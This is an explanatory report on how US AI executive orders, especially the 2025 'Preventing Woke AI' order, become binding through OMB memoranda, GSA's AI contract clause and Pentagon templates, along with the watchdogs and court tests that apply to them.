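# AI Executive Orders, Government Purchasing Rules and the Watchdogs Who Track Them

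## How a president's order reaches an AI company, and who watches

An executive order is a written instruction from the president of the United States to the federal agencies. Presidents have signed a series of them on artificial intelligence since 2019. On the day of signing, an order usually changes nothing at the companies that build AI, including frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models. An order binds agencies, and it reaches a private company only through some other legal power. With AI, that power has mostly been the government's position as a customer. An agency can decline to buy a product unless the seller accepts certain terms, and a president can tell agencies which terms to demand.

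The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 94 government-wide requirements in the AI laws, orders and guidance that applied in July 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In its summary, these requirements fall on federal bodies, not companies. The one that matters most to developers is that agencies must make sure their contracts for large language models (the technology behind chatbots) comply with the "Unbiased AI Principles" of a July 2025 order.

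### From the signature to the contract

That order, EO 14319, has produced contract language, so it is a good one to trace. President Trump signed it on 23 July 2025 under the title "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Agencies may now buy only language models that developers have built in line with two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment*, Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Covington & Burling, explain that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had until 20 November 2025 to write guidance. Agencies then had to add the principles to their new and existing language-model contracts, with a term that charges the seller "decommissioning costs" if its model does not comply.

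OMB is the White House office that supervises the agencies' budgets and management. Its memoranda turn a president's aims into instructions for agencies' buyers, and an order that depends on such a memorandum does little until OMB writes it. In December 2023 GAO reported that OMB had not produced required guidance on buying and using AI, so agencies could not write their own required plans. With EO 14319, OMB was only three weeks late. It issued memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

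Government contracting officers follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and their own agency's supplement to it. Amending the FAR normally takes formal rulemaking, with a public notice and time for comments. An agency can move faster by issuing a class deviation, which lets it depart from the regulation for a whole class of contracts and use a new clause immediately. It can also give its contracting officers wording to use, as the Pentagon did on 20 October 2026, almost fifteen months after the president signed the order. John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy, sent out three templates. The office that wants the software uses one to choose what the seller must disclose, and the other two contain wording for the invitation to bid and for the contract.

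Once a company signs a contract with such a clause, the clause binds it like any other term. M-26-04 tells agencies to treat compliance as material to a seller's eligibility and payment, so an agency can end the contract for default if the seller refuses to fix a fault. But agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", before they exercise an option to extend them. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it there too.

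The company decides how to respond. It could retrain the model it sells to everyone, build a separate government version, or leave the model alone and add a filter and a few standing instructions for federal users. It could also stop selling to the government. Depending on what it chooses, the public may notice no change, even if the clause fully binds the company.

A later president can also revoke the order that started the process. President Biden signed EO 14110, the main AI order of his term, in October 2023, and OMB issued its memorandum on buying AI in September 2024. Trump revoked the order four months later, on his first day back in office, but the memorandum stayed in effect until OMB replaced it in April 2025. Lawsuits are another risk. Presidents have long based their rules for contractors on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, a law meant to make federal buying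 economical and efficient, and judges have become more willing to hear challenges to such rules, according to Mondaq's *Navigating A New Judicial Landscape*.

### The ways the government buys AI

A clause only matters if it sits in the contract that the agency actually uses, and agencies have several kinds to pick from.

The General Services Administration (GSA) is the government's central buyer. It maintains the Federal Supply Schedules, standing contracts with pre-agreed prices and terms that other agencies can order from. If GSA adds a clause to a schedule contract, the clause applies to every agency that orders from it. GSA's influence has also grown. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to plan for GSA to buy common goods and services on their behalf, and sought to put it in charge of all government-wide contracts for information technology, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration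 Seeks To Consolidate Government Procurement, Eliminating Duplicative Contract Vehicles* (2025).

GSA also runs OneGov, a programme of government-wide deals with technology companies, some of which offer chatbots at very low prices. One negotiation can settle the terms for many agencies. GSA has a softer form of control through USAi, a site it launched in August 2025 where agencies can try out models from several developers. Lee and colleagues note that GSA plans to choose which models appear there.

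Other transaction agreements are deals that Congress allows some agencies, above all the Pentagon, to sign outside the FAR, so the FAR's standard clauses do not apply automatically and the two sides negotiate most of the terms. An April 2025 order gave these agreements a "general preference" in defence buying, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Orders Directing Major Changes To Defense Acquisition* (2025) reports. Commercial solutions openings, which agencies use to invite innovative products from companies that seldom sell to the government, also fall outside the FAR. A rule that exists only in the FAR could easily miss a large AI deal made by either route. Very small purchases raise a similar problem, since officials often pay for them by government credit card under the lightest procedures. In July 2025 OMB asked Congress to raise the ceiling for these purchases from $10,000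 to $100,000 over five years, according to Wiley's *OMB Proposes Procurement Law Changes To Support "Revolutionary FAR Overhaul"* (2025). Many chatbot subscriptions would fall under the higher ceiling.

Finally, an agency may get a model through a cloud company or another reseller, which holds the contract, and never deal with the developer. The clause then reaches the developer only as a flow-down, a term that the seller must impose on its own suppliers. The Pentagon acknowledges in its templates that what a contractor can disclose will depend on its place in the supply chain and its relationship with the developer. Resellers also alter models, so the developer may not be responsible if a government chatbot behaves oddly. Under M-26-04, a seller that did not build the model may have to disclose the controls it has added, such as content filters or system prompts (standing instructions that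 the model receives before the user's question).

### The orders so far

The table covers the main AI orders since 2023. Its last row covers a later order on contractors in general. The last column is the one to check when a new order appears.

| Signed | Order | What it does | Route to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | EO 14110 (Biden) | Sets a safety-minded AI policy for the whole government | Reporting rules for developers of large models; OMB guidance on buying. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
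| 23 January 2025 | EO 14179 | Starts work on an AI Action Plan and a rewrite of OMB's AI memoranda | OMB's new purchasing memorandum, M-25-22 (April 2025) |
| 23 July 2025 | EO 14319 | Limits agencies to language models that meet the Unbiased AI Principles | Contract clauses |
| December 2025 | Order on a national AI policy framework | Seeks one national policy in place of differing state laws | Indirect, through pressure on the states |
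| 2 June 2026 | EO 14409 | Sets up government testing of frontier models before release | Voluntary |
| 29 September 2026 | EO 14434 | Renames AI "Super Intelligence" in official documents | None |
| 29 September 2026 | Order on America.gov | Has GSA run a single conversational website for federal services | None, beyond any sale to GSA |
| 20 November 2026 | EO 14438 | Makes contractors report requests from Congress to the White House | Probably contract clauses, after OMB guidance |

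Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that the June 2026 order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release. That request made headlines as a sharp change of course, but companies are not required to comply. Some announcements that autumn were not orders. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits, and on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) separates these from the two orders signed in the same week.

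### "Super Intelligence" in official documents

EO 14434 contains no purchasing instruction, but it makes documents harder to find by changing the term agencies use for AI. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* has the full text. As far as the law permits, agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. They do not have to alter earlier regulations, contracts or grants. The new term has the same definition as "artificial intelligence" in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which roughly covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set.

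The new name does not change the rules. On 23 October 2026 the Marine Corps told its personnel to use the new term and said that acquisition and responsible-use rules stay the same, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office took its new name on 13 November, and its programmes and open solicitations continued. Anyone searching federal records will need to search for both terms, because a contract from August 2026 will use "AI" and a solicitation from November may use only "SI".

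The order could matter more later because it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence", a deadline that fell on 28 November 2026. The order doesn't require the White House to publish the proposal, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) points out, and only Congress can enact it. But many purchasing policies use the current definition, so a broader or narrower one could change which products the clauses cover.

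Trump's remarks have gone well beyond the text. On 28 November he wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Brit Hume Slaps Down Trump's SI Mandate* noted that the commission had announced no such rule. A binding rule would probably need formal rulemaking and could conflict with the First Amendment, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

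### Who watches, and with what powers

GAO can open a review on the authority of its head, the Comptroller General, without a request from Congress, as it did for its 2025 study of AI requirements. It cannot make agencies act on its advice. After the December 2023 review, it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and by July 2025 three agencies had carried out four of them. Officials at OMB and the White House science office declined to meet GAO's auditors for the 2025 study, although the science office sent written comments. GAO also rules on protests from companies that think an agency ran a competition unfairly, which lets rival sellers bring a purchase to public attention.

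Inspectors general work inside the agencies they check but answer to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can read the agency's records, audit its contracts and subpoena documents from contractors. They are about the best placed of anyone to answer the most basic question about EO 14319, which is whether the clauses are actually in the contracts.

Non-profit groups have no more legal power to compel anything than any citizen has. They can request records under the Freedom of Information Act (FIOA), sue if an agency withholds them, publish analysis and take up individual complaints. After Trump's remarks about the new term, FIRE, a free-speech group, published *Can Trump force Americans to call AI 'super intelligence'?*, which argues that the government may decide what words its staff use at work but not what words the public uses. It also invites anyone punished for saying "artificial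 intelligence" to submit a case.

Reporters have the same FOIA rights and also have sources. The trade press often reports first on purchasing documents that general newspapers would ignore. For example, the specialist outlet DefenseScoop broke the news of the Pentagon's October templates. The Vanguard USA followed up the story but said it had not seen the memo because the Pentagon office's website would not load. Investigative reporters rely more on leaks and on people inside the companies and agencies.

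Congress backs up all of these, since its committees can subpoena companies directly. EO 14438, issued in November 2026, targets that power. It requires contractors and subcontractors to "immediately" tell the White House and their agency about any congressional request concerning their federal work, and to follow instructions to withhold whatever the executive branch deems privileged. The order is not about AI, but it covers any frontier developer that sells to the government. Agencies are to consider ending the contracts of companies that disobey, or barring them from new ones. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*.

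The order leaves existing whistleblower laws in place, so a contractor's employee who reports serious wrongdoing to a member of Congress is still legally protected from retaliation, except in the intelligence agencies. Tillipman notes that these laws do not protect a company that answers a committee. The order's effect will depend on guidance from OMB, which has no deadline to issue it, and the new requirements will probably reach companies through contract clauses, according to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). OMB had not issued the guidance by 1 December 2026, when Arnold & Porter published *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026). The new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers, convenes on 3 January 2027.

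## Finding the binding words: from the 2025 "woke AI" order to contract clauses

The wording that an AI company must obey changed at every step between EO 14319 and the contract. President Trump told agencies to buy only truthful and politically neutral language models. OMB turned that into a demand for documents. GSA twice drafted a standard clause with a neutrality duty but dropped the duty from the final version, about three weeks before the Pentagon added such a duty to its own contract templates. The neutrality duty is therefore not the same in every contract, although the order alone suggests it would be.

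### What the order requires

The official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is three pages long, and much of the first page is argument that imposes no obligations. In section 1, Trump attacks "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI and complains about a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope and the Vikings in its pictures.

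Section 3 of the order requires agency heads buying large language models (LLMs) to "procure only those LLMs developed in accordance with" the two Unbiased AI Principles. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under the ideological neutrality principle, models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

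In section 4, Trump told OMB to let sellers be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or its test results, and to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. So a developer can apparently build in a viewpoint if it is open about it. But the requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" has no exception for disclosed viewpoints, and the order contains no test for deciding when a model has failed to meet it.

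The order does not itself exempt the military or the intelligence agencies, but it directs OMB to "make exceptions as appropriate for the use of LLMs in national security systems". "National security systems" is a legal category that roughly covers systems for intelligence, code-breaking, weapons and the command of forces, but not routine software such as payroll. An ordinary office chatbot at the Pentagon could therefore be inside or outside the category, depending on what staff use it for.

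Under section 4(b), the seller pays decommissioning costs only if the agency ends the contract because the seller broke it, "following a reasonable period to cure". Trump did not define or cap these costs. He also told agencies to add the cost and neutrality terms only as far as existing law allows, and section 5 gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. If an agency leaves the neutrality term out of a chatbot contract, a rival company or an advocacy group can't sue under the order, but it can complain to an inspector general or a reporter.

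### What OMB asks for

OMB carried out the order through memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which adds to two memoranda of 3 April 2025. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. When the White House (2025) announced the pair, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. Both memoranda still matter for reading the newer contracts. For example, GSA took its preference for American AI from M-25-22, and agencies need a seller's documents to complete the impact assessments that M-25-21 requires.

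M-26-04 applies to any LLM that an agency buys, whatever the agency does with it. It does not cover national security systems or AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. An agency that downloads a model under a free, open-source licence does not have to apply the requirements, though OMB wants it to check the model against the principles before using it.

Agencies must now "obtain sufficient information from the vendor" to judge whether a model complies. OMB divides that information into two levels.

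The minimum applies to every LLM purchase. The agency must ask for the following:

- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer lists permitted and forbidden uses;
- a model, system or data card, a summary of training, known risks and test scores;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

Large developers already publish most of this, so the minimum probably costs them little.

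An agency can ask for the enhanced level of information if the planned use calls for it, and OMB suggests that chatbots for the public may be such a case. The agency may then ask how training affected the model's factual accuracy, what the system prompt contains and which outputs the filters block. It may ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests, such as comparisons of a model's answers to paired political questions. It may also ask about any training done outside the United States and any change made to satisfy a foreign regulator.

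Bias tests appear only in the optional list, so an agency can buy a chatbot without seeing any bias test results. News coverage misled people about this split. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that OMB was directing sellers to measure and disclose political bias when they seek federal contracts. In a critique for Lawfare, Hickok (2026) argues that OMB lets sellers evaluate themselves and asks for too little scrutiny of existing contracts. The text supports her, since even at the enhanced level the agency relies on the seller's own results, and OMB nowhere requires agencies to test a model themselves.

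The contract requirement applied to any solicitation or order issued after 11 December 2025, the day OMB signed the memorandum, so a January 2026 contract without the principles broke OMB's instructions. The March 2026 deadline applied only to agencies' internal policies, which had to include a way for staff to report bad outputs. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

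OMB's memorandum repeats the order's neutrality principle almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". Its first footnote gives the order's number as 14139 instead of 14319, so a search for the correct number could miss that reference.

OMB did not repeat the order's decommissioning-cost term in M-26-04, so agencies have to take it from the order itself. OMB also supplied no standard clause, though it promises in a footnote that GSA will provide sample transparency terms in a repository that agencies would share.

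### One clause number, three texts

GSA's own clause is number 552.239-7001 in the GSAR, its supplement to the government-wide purchasing rules. GSA kept the number while rewriting nearly everything under it, so a reference to "GSAR 552.239-7001" is ambiguous without a date. Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) reports that GSA first circulated a draft in January 2026. On 6 March, GSA released the version that drew most of the protest, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The heading of that draft has "(FEB 2026) (GSAR Deviation)" after the title, in the style of a clause already in force, so a copy without the word "DRAFT" at the top of each page could easily be mistaken for one.

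GSA published a rewritten version in the Federal Register on 17 June and issued the final text on 28 September. The March column below follows GSA's draft. The other two columns rely mainly on two comparisons by the law firm Crowell & Moring, both published on Mondaq, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

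| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 revision | Final text (28 September, effective 19 October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which an LLM will process government data, except for common commercial products such as word processors and for incidental use | Purchases in which LLM functionality is a "material feature" and government data goes into or comes out of the LLM. The clause deletes itself for sellers' internal tools and incidental features |
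| Licence to use the model | Irrevocable during the contract, "for any lawful Government purpose". The system may not refuse work because of the seller's or developer's discretionary policies | Narrower than in March | Apparently the same as in June |
| Precedence over the seller's policies | Clause overrides the seller's and the developer's terms | Same | Same, but the clause does not displace other laws, mandatory clauses or the FAR's standard commercial terms |
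| Foreign components | Complete ban, including components that non-US entities make or control | Seller must "maximize" use of LLMs from companies incorporated in the US | Seller must maximise use of US systems with protection against foreign government control, and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Neutrality duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both Unbiased AI Principles | Duty to follow both principles, with a list of forbidden ways to build in bias | None. "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
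| Flow-down | No separate clauses, but the seller answers for every company that provides the AI | Four companion clauses, for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI and handle government data |
| Training on government data | Seller and developer may not do it | Same | Same, unless the contract expressly allows it |
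| Incident notice | Within 72 hours of discovering any confirmed or suspected security incident | Within 72 hours of any incident at a company handling government data | Within 72 hours, but only if the incident affects the LLM and may affect government data |

The licence in the March draft was a clear example of an any-lawful-use term, the kind at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. However, GSA wrote that the ban on refusals did not require the seller to retrain the model or change its weights. An agency and a seller could also renegotiate the licence in an individual order, but not the foreign ban or the neutrality duty, which GSA left off the list of negotiable paragraphs.

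By June GSA had narrowed the licence. Crowell & Moring's comparison of the June and final texts lists three changes to intellectual property terms, none of which affects the licence. All three versions include the precedence rule, under which the clause overrides a developer's usage policy where the two conflict. The narrower licence should lead to fewer conflicts.

The foreign ban changed the most. Taken literally, the March wording would have excluded any product with a component from a non-US developer, and such components are hard to avoid in software with open-source parts. In comments on the June text, PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the move to screening foreign ownership by risk. PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026) lists a remaining ban on components from entities that adversary governments control. If that is right,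 the June text was still stricter than a simple preference for American products. Summaries of the notice differ on points like this, so it is worth checking the notice itself.

Under the final text, a seller need not pass the foreign-control terms on to open-source components or to fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. This exception does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training code and data. Many of the best-known open models are open-weight. PSC had complained in August that open-weight developers could not work with the flow-down terms, and GSA only partly addressed that complaint.

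The final text also applies to a much narrower group of companies. In March, a consulting firm that used a chatbot to draft its own reports had reason to worry about having to comply. Under the final text it is outside the clause, as long as the government neither receives nor uses the tool and the contracting officer doesn't specify otherwise. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes the clause as a rule about delivering AI models, not using them. It also notes that a company that builds someone else's model into its product may have to meet the clause without controlling the model. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the seller must use best efforts to check its subcontractors and must report a material violation within 72 hours, a duty separate from reporting a security incident.

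### Why GSA gave up on the principles

GSA's first neutrality term was stricter than the order it was based on. The March draft kept the order's phrase about dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" and forbade sellers to encode partisan or ideological judgments in a system's outputs. But it left out the order's exception for judgments that the user requests or can readily see, and the "reasonable period to cure" before a seller has to pay decommissioning costs. A developer that openly published its viewpoint could therefore have complied with the order but violated the clause.

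Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) notes that GSA removed the reference to DEI in June. GSA also restored the seller's chance to fix a problem before termination and capped the seller's liability. It tightened the duty in other respects, listing the ways a seller might introduce bias: training data, fine-tuning, reference documents that the model retrieves, system prompts and other settings. According to PilieroMazza (2026), another law firm, the clause now covered fewer contractors but gave them far more detailed and enforceable obligations.

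Sellers had two main practical objections. One came from companies that sell or adapt models they did not build. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argue that such a seller can't guarantee that someone else's model is neutral. BSA, which represents software companies, said the principles were infeasible to implement and that contractors have no way to "flow up" requirements to the developer. A small reseller would have been in breach if a model fell short, even though it can hardly ask OpenAI or Google to retrain the model.

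The other objection was about testing. In both drafts, GSA claimed a right to test models with its own benchmarks and keep the tests secret. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point this out for the June text in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) argued that sellers would face arbitrary termination because they could not see the test they had failed. Political neutrality also has no agreed measure, so two officials could write reasonable tests that gave opposite results for the same model.

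The civil-liberties groups Electronic Frontier Foundation, Center for Democracy & Technology, Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn also flagged the principles as a key concern in a joint letter on the June text.

GSA has not explained the deletion in detail. A spokesperson said the agency wanted to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify what contractors must do and make the clause commercially workable. Procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the change with "Hallelujah" in FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, and took it as a sign that the requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. Her interpretation fits the objections, but it is not GSA's stated reason.

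Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes the sentence that replaced the principles. A contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions, prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Most of this wording comes from the order's truth-seeking principle, which GSA softened, while cutting the neutrality principle. Under "reasonable efforts", compliance also depends on the contractor's conduct rather than the model's answers, so one slanted answer would not by itself put the contractor in breach.

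Parts of the old approach remain elsewhere in the clause. On request, sellers must provide documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", which the clause no longer lists. The government may run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content". A seller must report any material change that materially increases output bias within seven days. GSA capped decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, but it also changed the suspension terms. The June draft let the government suspend a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", while the final text lets it suspend one "at any time".

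An administration that wanted to punish a developer for its model's politics has lost its most direct contractual basis for doing so, but has gained a broader power to suspend. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told FedScoop she worried that "ideological content" could mean whatever officials wanted. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected far less harm from the shorter text, but thought an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "objectivity" broadly.

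In the executive order, Trump told agencies to include terms "requiring that the procured LLM comply with the Unbiased AI Principles", but GSA's final clause no longer does so explicitly. GSA could argue that the documentation duty is enough, since OMB's own approach relies mostly on documents. M-26-04 still applies to each agency that orders through GSA, and OMB requires the terms in every "solicitation or order". An agency may therefore add the principles to its own order for a chatbot, so anyone checking a purchase needs both that order and the GSA contract it was placed under.

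### The Pentagon's version

The Defense Department's October templates, released one day after GSA's clause took effect, add both principles to solicitations and contracts. John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy, wrote, "Compliance with the E.O. and OMB Memorandum is mandatory," according to MeriTalk, a federal technology news site.

The guidance sets a procedure for enforcing the neutrality duty. If an output appears to violate the principles, the department sends the contractor a written notice, and the contractor has 15 business days to respond. MeriTalk does not report that missing this deadline ends the contract automatically. The templates also make the compliance terms material, in line with M-26-04. Contracting officers must also consider subcontractors that help provide the AI.

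Individual contracts may still differ. Tenaglia allowed the department's components to tailor the wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase, so officials can adjust the documents they request and the enforcement terms. He set no department-wide deadline for using the wording. OMB's memorandum does not bind national security systems, so the military's most sensitive uses of AI may fall outside the mandatory part. The 15-day term is therefore a default, and only the signed contract shows whether a company has accepted it.

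A developer that sells the same chatbot to both buyers must be able to show reasonable efforts towards accuracy under the GSA clause, but under an untailored Pentagon contract it may have three weeks to answer an allegation that a particular output was ideologically slanted. If it runs one model for everyone, it has to plan around the Pentagon's terms.

### Stopping too early

The order is the easiest document to find, but it isn't enough on its own. Its text would not appear word for word in a contract, because Trump left the exceptions, the documentation and most of the detail to others. Someone who read only the order would also think that sellers face unlimited decommissioning costs, but GSA has capped them.

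Drafts are riskier to rely on because they look like contract language. In March GSA postponed its AI clause and extended comments to 3 April, as GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported. Later that spring, National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) told sellers that the clause had "survived" and would arrive in Refresh 32, one of GSA's periodic updates to its schedule contracts. It advised them to list every AI system they used on schedule work, including internal tools, and to look for conflicts with the American-AI rule. GSA then rewrote the clause. Sellers that followed the advice spent time listing internal tools that the final text excludes and checking for conflicts with a rule that never took effect.

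Law-firm summaries are useful here, particularly because GSA said it did not expect to post a line-by-line comparison of the versions. But they can contain small but important errors. Crowell & Moring's article on the final text has "Final Rule" in its title, although the article correctly describes a deviation from the regulation. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that GSA approved the AI section in July. That can hardly be the date of the final wording, which reflects comments GSA accepted until 3 August. GSA may have approved an earlier version in July.

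The final clause is also in an unlikely place, memo RGO-2026-01, which GSA (2026) first issued on 15 January to carry out EO 14275, an order on simplifying procurement. GSA has updated the memo several times since. Someone searching for documents that implement the "woke AI" order would have little reason to open it. An attachment lists the effective date of each deviation, but in the July edition GSA (2026) lets contracting officers use new wording immediately, before that date, so a contract from early October could already contain the AI clause.

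### Has formal rulemaking begun?

Formal rulemaking had not begun when the clause took effect on 19 October 2026. MeriTalk reported that GSA said it would follow, with a public comment period, but Will had found no dates for it at the start of October. Until GSA rescinds the deviation or turns it into a regulation, the clause operates as agency policy. Whether GSA could lawfully use the clause before rulemaking is a separate legal question.

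The June notice is confusing because the Federal Register files it under "Proposed Rule", and several law firms called it one. But in the notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA asked for feedback before deciding on a "deviation and/or formal rulemaking". It chose the deviation first, so the comment period it has since promised is separate from the one that closed on 3 August. GSA has begun formal rulemaking on other parts of its regulation, including one on utility services with comments due by 4 November, so rulemaking on the AI clause may simply come later.

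To update this answer in December 2026, a reader can search the Federal Register for a new GSA notice, dated after 28 September, that proposes to amend parts 539 and 552 of the GSAR. For schedule contracts, the reader should also check Refresh 34, where GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November. GSA planned to change existing contracts through mass modifications, which it sends to all schedule holders at once. A company that held a schedule contract before then may not have the clause until its own contract changes, whatever the memo's effective date.

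## Checking whether the president may set the rule by contract

GSA's AI clause took effect in October 2026 before any formal rulemaking, and a seller could challenge it in court on that ground. The seller could also argue that no statute supports the clause or that it violates the First Amendment, which protects speech from government control. Readers can check any purchasing order for the same three problems. Presidents mostly won cases over such orders before 2021, but results have been mixed since.

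### Does a statute support the rule?

Congress passed the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, often called the Procurement Act, in 1949 to fix wasteful and scattered government buying. The Act created GSA, and its stated purpose is "an economical and efficient system" of federal purchasing. It lets the president "prescribe policies and directives" that he considers necessary to carry it out, as long as they are consistent with it. *Improving Economy and Efficiency in Federal Contracting* (2022), a George Mason University paper, counts 35 executive orders that relied on the Act between 1993 and March 2022.

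The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). In 1978 President Carter asked the whole economy to keep to voluntary limits on wages and prices, including a 7% ceiling on yearly pay rises. He also told agencies to refuse contracts above $5 million to companies that would not certify that they were complying. Labour unions sued, and the court upheld the programme by six votes to three. It asked whether the order had a "sufficiently close nexus", or link, to economy and efficiency. The majority found one because lower inflation would cut the government's own costs, even if an agency sometimes had to turn away the lowest bidder. They added that they were not writing the president a "blank check".

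An order can still fail if it conflicts with another law. In 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from awarding contracts over $100,000 to employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers. The D.C. Circuit struck the order down in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996) because the National Labor Relations Act leaves employers free to hire permanent replacements. Congress had recently considered, but not passed, a bill to take that freedom away. EO 14438, the November 2026 order on contractors' dealings with Congress, may face a similar objection, since other laws protect people who report wrongdoing to Congress.

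Courts may accept a weak link to efficiency. President Bush's 2001 order required contractors to post notices telling workers that they did not have to join a union, on the theory that informed workers are more productive. In *UAW–Labor Employment and Training Corporation v. Chao* (2003), the D.C. Circuit majority conceded that the link "may seem attenuated" and that someone could argue the opposite "with a straight face", but upheld the order under what it called Kahn's "lenient standards".

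Courts became much less lenient over President Biden's 2021 order on Covid-19 vaccination, which covered contractors' employees and people who shared a workplace with them. The government argued that a vaccinated workforce would make contracting more efficient, an argument at least as good as the one about notices. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit read the Act differently and rejected this argument. In its view, the statement of purpose gives the president no power of its own, and he can only instruct officials on how to use powers that Congress gave them elsewhere in the Act. The judges found that those powers probably did not include requiring vaccination. The Fifth Circuit and then, in January 2023, the Sixth Circuit agreed. Morrison Foerster's *Sixth Circuit Follows Suit in Affirming Preliminary Injunction* (2023) quotes the Sixth Circuit's view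 that the Act does not authorise a rule that "simply makes contractors more efficient".

The courts were not unanimous. The Ninth Circuit sided with Biden in Mayes v. Biden (2023), but he withdrew the mandate weeks later, and the court then vacated its decision because the case was moot. The Supreme Court never settled the question.

Biden's order raising contractors' minimum wage to $15 an hour split the courts again. The Tenth Circuit sided with the government in Bradford v. Department of Labor (2024), a case brought by river-rafting outfitters who work on federal land. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the government in Nebraska v. Su (2024). In February 2025 the Fifth Circuit upheld the wage order, although it had ruled against the vaccine mandate. Trump revoked the wage order the following month.

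Most of these differences depend on how a court reads the Act and how far the rule reaches beyond the work. A judge who follows Kahn asks whether the order plausibly saves money or improves performance, while a judge who follows the Eleventh Circuit looks for a specific power that officials already hold. An appeals court's decisions bind only the lower courts in its own region, so the outcome can depend on where the plaintiff sues. As for the rule's reach, a wage is an ordinary term of a job, while a vaccination also affects employees outside work.

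EO 14319 does well on both counts because, unlike the orders above, it describes the product. The D.C. Circuit in Kahn counted "quality" and "suitability" as part of economy and efficiency, and an agency that buys a chatbot has an obvious interest in accurate answers. The order can also meet the Eleventh Circuit's stricter test, because agencies already have the power to specify what they need.

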